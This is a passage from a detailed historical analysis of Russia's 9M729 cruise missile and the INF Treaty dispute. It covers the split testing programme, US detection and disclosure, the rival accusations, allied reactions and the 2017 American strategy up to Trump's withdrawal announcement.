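A worldwide ban would have suited Russia very well, because it was within range of more of these missiles than the United States was and would have given up nothing new. Lavrov also kept raising the idea after it had plainly stalled. But Moscow stood to gain from a refusal too, because Putin had already said that failure would make it hard for Russia to stay in the treaty. Huisken wondered at the time whether the appeal was a precursor to "unilateral steps" on the treaty. The proposal does not reveal much about Russia's motives, since Russia could benefit whether others accepted or rejected it.

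The history of the 9M729 is better evidence. Anderson and Nelson write that the Kremlin decided to violate the treaty after its diplomacy had failed, but the dates do not fit that order well. The Congressional Research Service notes that American intelligence believes Russia began developing the missile in secret "probably by the mid-2000s", which would be before the appeal or, at the latest, around the same time. *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (Ford, 2025) dates the first illegal test to 2008, the same year that Lavrov presented his outline.

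The treaty did not forbid design work, so the Russian government could have wanted a global ban while preparing a missile in case it did not get one. The foreign ministry may well have been sincere while the defence ministry no longer cared how other countries responded. But Russia went ahead with the programme before the diplomacy had run its course, and this counts against Moscow as a whole.

Russia also did not use the refusals as grounds for withdrawal, though Putin and Baluyevsky had prepared the case for it. It could probably have withdrawn under Article XV by citing the missiles of China, Iran and Pakistan. But withdrawing would have freed the United States to build the same weapons, while a secret programme left it bound until it found out and acted.

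## How Russia tested the 9M729 and how the United States found out, 2008–2014

Before Russia could field the 9M729, its engineers had to learn whether the missile could fly its full range and whether a crew could fire it from its launch truck. One long flight from a truck would have answered both questions, but it would also have broken the treaty where American sensors could detect it. By the American account, Russia instead split the work into two kinds of test, each of which looked legal under the treaty's rules for measuring and classifying cruise missiles.

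### What the treaty counted as a banned cruise missile

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019) lists four conditions that brought a missile under the ban. It had to be a cruise missile, carry a weapon, be ground-launched, and have a range of 500 to 5,500 km. The last two were harder to judge.

The treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly on all its fuel, regardless of how far it flew in tests. For example, a hypothetical missile that carries 400 kg of fuel and burns 0.2 kg per kilometre has a range of 2,000 km, well inside the ban. On a 480 km test flight, it would burn only 96 kg. A legal missile with room for only 96 kg of fuel could make the same flight, and a radar track would look the same for both. An observer who knew the fuel load would also need the burn rate, which changes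 with altitude and route. At 0.25 kg per kilometre, the first missile's range would be only 1,600 km. The Congressional Research Service concludes that one observed flight would rarely be enough to estimate a cruise missile's maximum range.

Article VII of the treaty, in the text reprinted by the Arms Control Association, also classified missiles by type. If one ground-launched missile was of intermediate range, every other missile of its type counted as intermediate-range too, even if its owner had altered it to fly a shorter distance. Russia therefore could not keep a short-range version of the same type. Once a crew had loaded a banned missile into a launcher, or fired one from it, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of the banned missile and became illegal too.

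The fixed-launcher exception let navies and air forces test their missiles on land, but only at a test site and from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-launched missiles. Satellite images could show whether a test met these conditions. The missile also had to be one that its owner did not intend to launch from the ground, which satellites could not check. The same long flight from the same pad was legal if the designers meant the missile for a ship and illegal if they meant it for a truck. The treaty did not require either side to announce such tests or name the missile it was testing.

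### Long flights from a fixed launcher, short flights from a truck

Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, described the test programme to reporters at the end of November 2018. His office published the remarks as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Russia had assigned the missile's development to Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg. Novator was also working on a cruise missile for the Iskander, a short-range system that the treaty allowed, and on the Kalibr family of naval cruise missiles.

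The State Department added details the following August. The developers installed a fixed launcher at Kapustin Yar, a missile range in western Russia, in an area where Russia had previously tested legal missiles. They flew the 9M729 from it to distances "well over" 500 km. Later they fired the missile from a mobile launcher there and kept those flights under 500 km. Russia was also flying the Iskander's cruise missile from the same range, and Coats thought Russia had probably counted on those flights as cover. Russia had finished the 9M729 flight tests by 2015.

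Neither kind of test proved much by itself. Navies normally test new missiles for their ships with long flights from a fixed launcher, and armies test legal short-range missiles with short flights from a truck. But if the missile was the same in both, the long flights showed that its range was over 500 km, and the short flights from a truck showed that Russia meant to use it from the ground. The exception therefore did not apply, and Russia had broken the treaty from its first long flight. The type rules also banned every copy of the missile and every launcher like the one that had fired it. Outsiders could not tell that the first long flight was illegal until they connected it with the truck.

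The accusation depended on Russia having used the same missile in both steps of the test programme. Coats did not explain how the agencies knew that it had. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asia-Pacific affairs, suggested that they would have needed advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile radios to its engineers during flight. American officials have not published any telemetry, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports the two-step programme as an American allegation.

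There are still good reasons to believe Coats's account. It fits what Barack Obama's officials had said three years earlier about why the tests were hard to interpret, and Coats served under Trump, whose officials had no interest in making excuses for Obama's. Coats also said that Russia had never answered questions about the long flights, although it denied everything else. Evidence about the missile's range from outside the intelligence agencies came only after 2022, when Russia used the missile against Ukraine.

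### From the first test to the public accusation

American intelligence agencies saw Russia begin testing a new cruise missile in 2008. In mid-September 2010 they told two Senate committees about a possible problem with the INF Treaty. According to Gordon's New York Times report, *US Says Russia Violated Arms Treaty* (2014), the Obama administration had concluded by the end of 2011 that the tests were a compliance concern and had begun to brief Congress about them.

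Gottemoeller, who had joined the State Department under Obama, first raised the tests with Russian officials in May 2013. The United States told its NATO allies about them in January 2014 (Atlantic Council, *US Disclosed to NATO that Russia is Testing New Missile*), and the New York Times reported them that month. On 28 July 2014, Obama told Putin in a letter that Russia had violated the treaty. At about the same time, the State Department published the finding in its annual report on compliance with arms agreements.

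The published finding was only that Russia had broken its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range. It did not include the missile's name or the number or dates of the tests. A senior official told Arms Control Today that the tests had taken place at Kapustin Yar and that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in their assessment. Russia had begun the tests six years earlier and was close to finishing them.

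### Slow evidence or a Senate vote

Gottemoeller explained the delay at a joint hearing on 1 December 2015 (House Armed Services Committee, 2016). She said the United States had seen the tests begin in 2008 but had no indication at the time that they broke the treaty. Russia could legally have been developing a new missile for ships or aircraft. It became clear only in 2011 that the missile was ground-launched. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the hearing, confronted her with a Denver Post interview in which she appeared to say that Russia had started testing a ground-launched missile in 2008. She replied that the newspaper had misquoted her.

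Several Republican senators suspected a political motive. In 2010 the administration was seeking Senate approval for New START, a new treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Approval required a two-thirds majority, so the administration needed Republican votes, and it could have lost some of them if news had come out that Russia was cheating on an older treaty. Gottemoeller had been the main American negotiator of New START. In 2014 Senator Marco Rubio suggested that the government might have known about the missile even while it was negotiating New START, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Good Allies Share Bad News Too*.

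The senators' best evidence came from Brian McKeon, who had been Vice President Joe Biden's main liaison on New START in 2010. He testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2014 as Obama's nominee for a Pentagon post. *Admin. Official* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) reports him saying that the intelligence agencies had flagged an "issue" in mid-September 2010 and that two Senate committees had heard about it a day before the Foreign Relations Committee voted on New START. *Gottemoeller Confirmed by Senate* (Arms Control Today, 2014) gives a more tentative version, in which the agencies "might have" flagged it "literally the day before" the vote of 16 September.

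McKeon's testimony is awkward both for Gottemoeller, who dated the discovery to 2011, and for the senators, because it means that the committees had the information before they voted. When the Foreign Relations Committee met on 16 September, James Risch, a Republican, asked it to stop because of "very serious information" that the intelligence agencies had brought the day before. After the meeting he said that the information concerned Russian cheating, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Approves New START* (2010). McKeon also testified that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, raised the issue at a briefing for all senators later that month.

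Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, who pursued the matter hardest, were not satisfied. They wrote that they were "convinced" the administration had failed to tell the Senate about a potential breach of one treaty while asking it to approve another. Ayotte argued that Congress should have been fully informed however the agencies interpreted the information. Her point about disclosure is fair, but failing to disclose a potential breach is a much less serious charge than hiding a known violation.

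The dates in 2010 and 2011 can both be right if the agencies noticed something odd in 2010 without knowing whether it broke the treaty, then learned in 2011 that the missile flew from a truck. Coats's account makes this plausible, since long flights from a fixed launcher would have looked like tests of a naval missile. But he did not say when the flights from the mobile launcher began. If the United States had seen one before the Senate approved New START in December 2010, Gottemoeller's explanation would be hard to accept. What senators heard in their briefings is still secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

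The Obama administration was not responsible for all of the silence. *Wicker, Ayotte Call on DOD Inspector General to Examine Russian INF Treaty* (2014), from Senator Wicker's office, announced a request for an inquiry into what the Pentagon had known during New START and why the compliance report for 2005 to 2008, when Bush was president, had not mentioned the problem. The government published no annual compliance reports between 2005 and 2010.

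Slow evidence probably explains most of the delay up to the end of 2011. It doesn't explain the next year and a half, when the administration thought it had a compliance problem but had not yet raised it with Moscow. New START doesn't explain that period either, because it was already in force. The Congressional Research Service mentions a broader suspicion that officials wanted to protect their whole arms control agenda with Russia. This fits the later period better, because Obama was still hoping for further nuclear cuts and Gottemoeller told senators in September 2013 that the administration was pursuing another treaty. The agencies may also have wanted to see more test flights before making an accusation. The 14 months after Gottemoeller raised the matter in May 2013 are easier to understand, because Russia sent an answer that McKeon called unsatisfactory and the administration then had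 to reach a formal legal finding.

### The missiles that outsiders suspected

The State Department did not name the missile in 2014, so independent analysts tried to identify it. They had three main candidates.

The most popular candidate for the missile in violation was the R-500 (9M728), the Iskander's cruise missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) made the case for it. Russia had apparently first launched it at Kapustin Yar in May 2007, photographs suggested that it was about the size of a long-range naval missile, and published estimates of its range ran from 500 km to 2,000 km. The Federation suggested that the early flights might have been short and that a longer one in 2012 or 2013 might have revealed the violation. By Coats's account, the long flights came first.

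Gottemoeller ruled out the Iskander in December 2014, and the Federation of American Scientists added a note to its article saying so. In 2017 the State Department reported that it had given Russia information showing that the offending missile was not the R-500, the Iskander's cruise missile. The guess was still close, since Novator designed both missiles, they closely resemble each other, and Russia tested them at the same site.

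A more forgiving theory was that Russia had fired a legal naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher. Representative Brad Sherman raised this possibility at a hearing in April 2014. That October a Russian newspaper reported a 2,600 km flight in 2013 and quoted a defence ministry source who said the missile was a naval one, fired from a "ground-based platform" to save money and make data easier to collect. The theory came up again in October 2015, when Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr missiles more than 1,500 km at targets in Syria. If the theory was right, Russia had committed a technical breach that it could have fixed by changing its test equipment.

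Administration officials rejected the theory every time it came up. According to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Impasse*, McKeon told Congress in December 2014 that the evidence was "conclusive" and that Russia had tested "a real system". A year later Gottemoeller said it was not "a technicality, a one-off event, or a case of mistaken identity". The officials had a reason to insist, since they would have looked foolish if six years of work had uncovered only a procedural violation. But the Congressional Research Service raises two other objections. The theory depends on a single improper test, while the United States had collected its evidence over several. There is also no public sign that Russian officials offered this excuse in their meetings with the Americans, although it would have been the easiest one to make.

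Russia began deploying the missile with ground units in December 2016, which ruled out the theory that it was only test equipment. The theory's supporters were still right that the legality of a long flight depended on the launcher and on the missile's purpose. McKeon also said in his 2014 testimony that Russia had tested the system "well into" the banned ranges, which sounded like a long flight from a mobile launcher. If Coats was right that no flight from a mobile launcher had gone beyond 500 km, McKeon must have meant the flights from the fixed launcher.

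### The RS-26

The third candidate was a ballistic missile, the RS-26, and it raised a different question about the treaty. Unclassified reports describe four test flights. The first two were from Plesetsk, in northern Russia, to the Kura range in the far east, about 5,800 km away. One failed in September 2011 and the other succeeded in May 2012. In October 2012 and June 2013 the missile flew only about 2,050 km, from Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan in Kazakhstan.

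The INF Treaty classified a new ballistic missile by its longest test flight. The RS-26 had flown 5,800 km, just over the treaty's 5,500 km limit, so it counted as an intercontinental missile, outside the INF Treaty and subject to New START. The two shorter flights that critics pointed to were therefore legal, and Russia could make as many more as it liked.

Senators had spotted this gap in 1988 while considering whether to approve the INF Treaty. They asked whether the Soviet Union could build something like the SS-20, fly it once beyond 5,500 km, and then test it at intermediate range. Maynard Glitman, the lead American negotiator, said that a single long flight would put the missile outside the treaty. The State Department later qualified this in a letter, writing that the missile might still count as a new intermediate-range type if the long flight used a different configuration from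 the others, such as one light warhead instead of several. The letter did not say whether Moscow agreed.

Under that interpretation, only the flight of June 2013 is in doubt. The first three missiles reportedly carried a single warhead each, but the fourth carried a "new combat payload" that may have consisted of several. Russia may also have had an innocent reason for the short route. It tests its missile defence radars at Sary-Shagan, and had flown older SS-25s there to learn how a missile might get past such defences. Whether the flight broke the treaty depends on details of the payload that are not public. Some analysts thought the RS-26 got round the purpose of the treaty without breaking its terms, which seems about right if Russia meant the missile mainly for targets in Europe or Asia.

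The 2014 American finding, however, concerned a cruise missile, and in 2017 and 2018 the State Department explicitly said that the offending weapon was not the RS-26. Press reports had correctly identified the missile by September 2015 as the SSC-X-8, its NATO designation. (The "X" marks an experimental missile, and NATO dropped it after Russia deployed the weapon.) The United States released the Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) notes that the State Department gave its fullest public account on 22 August 2019, 20 days after the treaty had ended.

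### Whether longer inspections would have caught it

The inspections ended in 2001, about seven years before the first test. Nelson (2019), in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control*, argues that the treaty lost value when it stopped providing information, and that verification should last as long as the agreement it serves. Whether continued American inspections would have deterred Russia from building the 9M729, or caught it doing so, depends on where the inspectors could have gone and what they could have learned there.

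U.S. inspectors could not have visited the factory, because Article XI excluded missile factories from short-notice inspections. The monitoring post at Votkinsk checked only for ballistic missiles and was several hundred kilometres west of Yekaterinburg, where Novator was based.

Inspectors would have had a better chance of finding the missile at Kapustin Yar. The treaty counted test ranges among the support facilities open to short-notice visits, so inspectors could have gone to any range on the exchanged lists. But the final quota allowed only ten visits a year across all the sites still open to inspection, so they would seldom have been there. Russia would also have known that a team was coming at least 20 hours before it learned which site the team wanted to visit, which is ample time to drive a truck carrying the missile off a test range. A team that did come across the missile would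 have found it among Iskander systems that Russia was allowed to have, one type of which fired a very similar cruise missile.

If inspectors had found one of the missiles anyway and measured it, its size would have told them roughly how much fuel it could hold. The 400 kg of fuel in the earlier example would fill about 500 litres, at roughly 0.8 kg per litre, and the 96 kg would fill 120. But a body with room for the larger tank might contain the smaller one and a bigger warhead. Russia later gave more or less this explanation for why the 9M729 was longer than the 9M728. To rule it out, inspectors would have needed to open the missile and measure its tank, which they had no right to do on the treaty's visits, and to know how much fuel its engine burned. When Russia offered to display the missile in January 2019, the American under secretary of state Andrea Thompson objected that an inspection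 could not confirm how far it flew.

Inspections could have helped more with the other half of the problem, showing that the missiles on the fixed launcher and the truck were the same. Matching measurements from both would have been good evidence. But Russia could have replied that it had built a ground missile and a naval missile with the same body and different fuel tanks, or it could have moved the truck tests to a place not on the lists.

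Continued inspections might still have deterred Russia, since its leaders would have had to plan around them every year without being sure of evading them. That is the best argument for Nelson's view, and it is hard to test. But the old inspections would probably not have found this missile, even if renewed unchanged.

Other rules would have done more. The parties could have required advance notice of every long-range test from a fixed launcher, including the name of the missile, so that Russia would have had to declare a false purpose in writing. They could have allowed visits to suspect sites outside the lists. They could also have exchanged telemetry from cruise missile tests, as START I had required for long-range ballistic missiles, which would have helped show how much fuel a missile used and which missile it was. Each rule would have exposed American sea- and air-launched missiles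 to the same scrutiny, and the United States had a great many of them.

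## Accusations, denials and counter-accusations, 2014–2018

Russia rejected the American finding in August 2014. Each year for the next four years, the State Department repeated its accusation in its compliance report, usually with a little more detail, and Moscow replied that it had seen no proof and that the United States was the one breaking the treaty.

### The compliance reports and the deployment

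American and Russian officials met on 11 September 2014 to discuss only the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Americans called the meeting a "useful exchange of views" but said it had not eased their concerns. The Russians denied the violation, complained that the Americans had given them no details, and raised grievances of their own. Another meeting in April 2015 got no further.

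The State Department added only a legal point in its 2015 report, published on 5 June, writing that the ban covered every missile of the offending type and every launcher of the type used to fire it. It also wrote that all the parties had an interest in Russia staying in the treaty, a sentence it left out of the next year's report. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that month that the United States would not let Russia gain "a significant military advantage" from the violation, as Reif reported in *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*.

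The 2016 report still did not include the type of missile, the number of tests or their location, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.: Russian INF Treaty Breach Persists*. Three days after its release, the Russian foreign ministry replied in *Comment by the MFA of Russia* (2016) that the accusations were "absolutely unfounded" and that Washington had offered no objective facts to support them. The complaint about evidence was fair on the public record, since someone who had read all three reports would have learned little more than that the United States thought Russia had a banned cruise missile.

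American officials still believed that Russia had not deployed the missile. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that the talks had done some good, because Russia knew that the United States had exposed its programme and that going further would confirm to the world that it was cheating. In October 2016, officials told the New York Times that Russia was making more of the missiles than it needed for tests.

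The United States then called a session of the Special Verification Commission, and delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016. It was the commission's first session since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service, or since October 2003, according to the U.S. State Department. Afterwards the delegations announced that they had discussed compliance but did not disclose what anyone had said.

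Russia began the deployment the next month. One unit stayed at Kapustin Yar and another moved to a base elsewhere in the country. The New York Times reported this on 14 February 2017, and General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed it to a House committee on 8 March. Selva said Russia had deployed the missile deliberately to threaten NATO facilities and showed no inclination to return to compliance. Exposing the violation may have delayed the deployment for a year or so, as Gottemoeller had hoped, but the missile finished its flight tests only in 2015 and may not have been ready sooner.

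Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded to the newspaper's report by saying that Russia had received no formal notice of a compliance problem (The Moscow Times, 2017). This is hard to believe, since Obama had written to Putin about the violation in July 2014 and the commission had met to discuss it three months before Peskov spoke.

The State Department's report of April 2017 was more useful to outsiders because it listed what American officials had told the Russians in private. According to the report, they had provided Russia's internal designation for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests, and had described how Russia had tried to disguise the programme. The department called this "more than enough information for the Russian side to identify the missile". Nobody outside the two governments could check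 the list, but if it was accurate, Moscow could no longer plausibly complain that it did not know which missile the Americans meant.

### From an unknown missile to one that flew 480 km

In a speech at the Wilson Center in Washington on 29 November 2017, Christopher Ford, who handled arms control on Trump's National Security Council, announced that the Russians called the missile the 9M729. Ford writes that he did so because Moscow kept dismissing the accusation as a fantasy. The Russian foreign ministry replied that Russia was complying with the treaty and was willing to talk, but not under ultimatums or military pressure, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. In December the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, became the first Russian official to admit that the 9M729 existed, according to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*,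 but she denied that it broke the treaty.

Novator's general director had mentioned the 9M729 in public before the Americans named it. At an anniversary ceremony at Kapustin Yar in March 2017, he listed it among the missiles that had passed their tests there. The ministry also had the company's name, the coordinates and a chassis number, which cannot have fitted many missiles. One could say in Moscow's defence that its position had not changed, and that it answered once the Americans named a missile in public.

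The commission met again in Geneva from 12 to 14 December 2017. The participants agreed that the treaty still mattered and that they would work to preserve it. Russia reportedly denied that the missile had ever flown to a banned range, or that telemetry from its tests supported the American conclusion.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that a dispute like this could take years to settle, citing one over a Soviet radar. In 1983 the United States spotted the radar, which appeared to violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, but this one stood in the interior and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987, admitted a technical violation in 1989 and began to dismantle the radar in 1990. The radar's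 location and direction were visible to everyone, whereas the dispute over the 9M729 concerned the amount of fuel inside the missile.

Russia gave its fullest technical answer only after Trump had announced that he was leaving the treaty. On 26 November 2018 the deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the 9M729 was an upgraded Iskander missile. He said Russia had fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017 and it had flown "less than 480 km". In January 2019 Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveevsky, the commander of Russia's missile troops and artillery, gave engineering details, which Janes reported. He said the 9M729 had the same booster, engine and fuel load as the legal 9M728. Its container was 53 cm longer, he said, because the missile had a more powerful warhead and better guidance, and the heavier warhead slightly reduced its range. He added that the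 factory delivered the missile in a sealed container, so crews could not add fuel in the field.

This was a serious defence, because it addressed the missile's fuel, on which the treaty's range rule depended. If the 9M728 was legal, a heavier missile with the same engine and fuel very probably was too. But only Russia knew the fuel load. The flight Russia cited also took place more than three years after the public accusation, when Moscow had a strong reason to stage a short one, and it was not evidence about the flights from the fixed launcher that the Americans were complaining about.

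Matveevsky said that all tests of surface-to-surface missiles at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) points out that this was a very strong statement, because it directly contradicted the American claim of flights "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher. Matveevsky may have used "surface-to-surface" to exclude a missile that Russia had registered as a naval one, but he did not say so. If he was not excluding such a missile, one of the two governments was wrong about a simple fact that both could check.

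### What Russia asked to see

In TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), Ryabkov also said that Russia had wanted the Americans to name the missile, identify the test launches that allegedly broke the treaty, and supply the objective data behind their conclusion that the missile flew too far. He said that they had failed to do so. By the American account, Russia had the coordinates of the tests by April 2017 and the missile's name by the end of that November. The remaining item was the range data, which Ryabkov called the most important and which Washington never published.

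The State Department thought the Russians were demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. That may well be true, but an innocent government would also have asked for more information, to check the accusation.

American experts could have tested Russia's claim without exposing American sources. In January 2018 a commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show them the parts of the missile that determined its range, such as the fuel tanks, and cover the rest. The United States had agreed to a similar exhibition under New START, to prove to Russian experts that its B-1 bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. An exhibition would not have revealed whether Russia had built other versions of the missile, but a small tank would have been evidence in Russia's favour. Russia displayed nothing until a year later, when it showed journalists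 and foreign attachés the missile's canister.

### Target missiles, armed drones and a launcher in Romania

Moscow denied the American charge and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its target missiles, its armed drones and a missile-defence launcher in Romania. Ryabkov insisted in 2015 that these were "a real concern" and not an excuse, according to TASS's *Deputy FM*. The foreign ministry said that it had been complaining about the targets and the drones for 15 years. Russia's complaints about the Hera target rocket date from 2000, long before the American accusation, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Russia pressed its complaints harder after the American finding of 2014.

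Russia extended its old complaint about the Hera target missile to target missiles in general. Its foreign ministry argued that they had the characteristics of banned missiles, and that the tests helped the Americans improve key parts of such weapons. Russian officials also suspected that some targets contained guidance parts from the old Pershings.

The American answer had not changed much either. McKeon told Congress in 2014 that the treaty banned missiles flight-tested or deployed "for weapons delivery", and that its exception for research boosters covered target missiles, which had never carried a warhead. The treaty's rules for scrapping missiles also allowed guidance parts to be reused. The Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the Russian complaint that overcomes these clauses. Russia's remaining point, that launching targets keeps engineers in practice, is reasonable, but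 the negotiators knowingly accepted this when they allowed the research.

Russia's argument that American armed drones violated the treaty was stronger than it sounds. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Read literally, that definition seems to cover a large American drone, which takes off from the ground, flies on wings with nobody aboard, and drops bombs at distances within the banned range.

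McKeon replied that drones were "two-way, reusable systems", which the treaty did not limit. The Congressional Research Service largely agrees. A drone carries weapons and returns, whereas a cruise missile is itself the weapon and is destroyed in use. A drone also takes off and lands like an aircraft, without a launcher. The Service adds that drones may not count as unmanned because people pilot them from the ground. This is less convincing, since nobody is on board. Even so, the American reading is the sensible one. The 1987 negotiators wanted to eliminate missiles, and the Russian reading would have banned any long-range armed drone that Russia built as well. The two governments could have clarified the definition in the commission if they had been on better terms.

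Russia's strongest case concerned the Mk-41, a vertical launcher that American warships use to fire both missile-defence interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed Mk-41 launchers on land at Deveselu, Romania, to hold interceptors, and was planning another site in Poland. The Romanian site became operational in May 2016. Mikhail Ulyanov of the Russian foreign ministry called its launchers "a massive breach of the INF Treaty", because they could fire Tomahawks.

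The treaty did not quite cover Mk-41 launchers on land. A missile counted as ground-launched once a land launcher had fired it, and a launcher was banned only once it had fired a ground-launched cruise missile. A Tomahawk fired from a ship was a naval missile, and nobody had fired one from an Mk-41 on land. The Congressional Research Service calls the definitions "somewhat circular" and finds Russia's complaint "somewhat logical" but inconsistent with the treaty's wording.

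In a December 2017 fact sheet, the State Department also argued that the launcher in Romania shared some structural parts with the one on ships but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. These differences were not visible from outside. Other arms agreements had required similar systems with different purposes to differ visibly in ways that affected what they could do, but the INF Treaty did not. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the United States might have taken extra steps to reassure Russia for political reasons, even though the law did not require them.

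That seems right, and the American refusal looks worse in hindsight, because the United States fired a cruise missile from an Mk-41 on land in August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended. The test showed that converting the design for use on land was practical, though not that the Romanian site at Deveselu could have done the same. Each side was asking the other to trust its word, the United States about the software in a launcher and Russia about the fuel in a missile. The cases were still not equal, because the United States said it had watched the 9M729 fly, while Russia had no evidence that anyone had loaded a Tomahawk at Deveselu.

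### Why the allies were slow to agree

NATO's members first heard about the missile in January 2014, but for years their joint statements stopped short of accusing Russia. At their summit in Wales in September 2014, they called on Russia to preserve the treaty through "full and verifiable compliance". In December 2017 they affirmed that the United States was complying, and urged Russia to address their concerns "in a substantial and transparent way". At the summit of July 2018, four years after the American finding, they still only inferred a violation, saying that without a credible answer from Russia, "the most plausible assessment would be that Russia is in violation".

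Most NATO allies had not seen all the evidence that Russia was violating the treaty, which was one reason they were slow to accept the American finding. Ford writes that the Americans could share everything relevant with Britain through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but only some of it with the rest of NATO. Britain accepted the finding first, while France and Germany held out much longer. According to Ford, the French hinted that they might accept it if the United States let them into the Five Eyes, and the Americans politely declined. In *Russia Must Immediately Resolve INF Treaty Noncompliance Issue*, the Arms Control Association argued that the secrecy had made it easier for Russia to deny the violation and harder for allies to put pressure on it.

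Ford thinks politics mattered as well. He describes the French and especially the Germans as unsettled by the thought of a treaty collapsing, and more comfortable ignoring the violation than admitting it. They also distrusted Trump and did not want to give American opponents of arms control a victory. Ford was one of the officials trying to persuade them, so he is not a neutral witness. But a European government could reasonably worry that endorsing the American finding would give Washington a good reason to leave the treaty, and that Russia could then aim the missiles at Europe.

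On 27 November 2018, the Dutch government went further than NATO had. The foreign minister, Stef Blok, and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, wrote to parliament that the Netherlands could "independently confirm" that Russia had developed the 9M729, a missile with a range of more than 500 km, and was now introducing it. Their letter, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), also called Russia's explanations inconsistent. They wrote that Russia had completely denied the missile's existence to the Americans until 2017, then admitted it existed but denied that it violated the treaty.

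The Dutch letter is the best public corroboration from this period. The Netherlands was outside the Five Eyes, and its ministers did not want the treaty to end and promised parliament they would keep working to save it. But they published no data, and "independently" could mean either that Dutch agencies had collected their own intelligence or that they had made their own assessment of intelligence from others. Politics may also have influenced the timing, since Trump had announced the withdrawal five weeks earlier.

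Coats went to Brussels at about the same time to brief NATO officials, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. NATO's foreign ministers accepted the American finding on 4 December. Ford attributes the change partly to the growing number of deployed Russian missiles and partly to the allies' realisation that the United States would leave whether they agreed or not.

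Governments outside the alliance were harder to persuade. On 21 December 2018, the UN General Assembly rejected a Russian resolution about the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions.

### The American strategy of December 2017

The Obama administration had mostly relied on talks. The Pentagon reviewed military options in 2014, including new American missiles, but the government kept the results secret. Trump's officials spent much of 2017 on their own review. On 8 December, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, they announced an "integrated strategy" with diplomatic, military and economic parts. Their stated aim was still to save the treaty. Thomas Shannon, a senior State Department official, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the administration valued it as "a pillar of international security and stability".

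The diplomatic part consisted of more talks, in the commission and elsewhere, and a search for what the State Department called an "off ramp", a settlement that Russia might accept. For the military part, the Pentagon began research on a conventional ground-launched missile of the banned range. The treaty allowed research and design but not production or flight tests, and the White House told the Pentagon to stop just short of those. Congress authorised $58 million for work on defences and weapons to counter the Russian missile. The economic part made it harder for Novator and Titan, the two firms that had worked on the missile, to buy American goods. The administration promised to drop the research and the export restrictions if Russia returned to compliance.

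Ford had already explained the approach to Russia's ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, on 6 November. It was meant to make Moscow choose between keeping the treaty and facing a competing American missile. The administration had the 1980s in mind, and its early 2018 nuclear policy review quoted Shultz's view that the Soviets would not have negotiated seriously if the West had not deployed its missiles.

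In 2017, however, Russian leaders faced only an American research programme, whereas Soviet leaders in 1983 had faced Pershing IIs in West Germany. The programme's engineers could not flight-test a missile without breaking the treaty, and there was no obvious place in Europe to put one. In November 2018 several senators introduced a bill to withhold money for such a missile until the administration could identify an ally formally willing to host it. When newspapers reported in June 2015 that the United States was considering new land-based missiles, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Moscow had paid the report much attention, but Russia still deployed the 9M729 a year and a half later.

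Washington also asked a great deal of Russia, which would have had to verifiably destroy every 9M729, every launcher and all the supporting equipment, and in effect admit that it had lied since 2013. In return, the United States would end a research project and remove two firms from an export blacklist. The blacklisting was a mild penalty for companies that made missiles for the Russian army. In the nuclear review, the United States offered a possible concession on a new sea-launched nuclear missile, but only if Russia, besides giving up the 9M729, cut its shorter-range nuclear arsenal and corrected its "other destabilizing behaviors".

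The Russian leadership also probably did not value the treaty enough to give up the missile for it. In October 2017 Putin described the treaty as "unilateral disarmament by the Soviet side". Russian ministers had been asking about ways out since the mid-2000s, so the prospect of its collapse was a weak threat. The Americans might have had better odds if they had begun the research in 2014, when Russia could have dropped the missile quietly before any unit had it. Members of Congress proposed this in July of that year. It might still have failed, but by 2017 Russia had put several years of work into the missile and had at least two units in the field, which made it harder to give up.

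The experts met again on 20 and 21 June 2018. Russia denied the violation and repeated its charges against the United States. On 20 October, Trump announced that he would end the treaty, less than a year after his officials had set out their plan to save it.

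## China's missile force and the American argument over staying, to 2018

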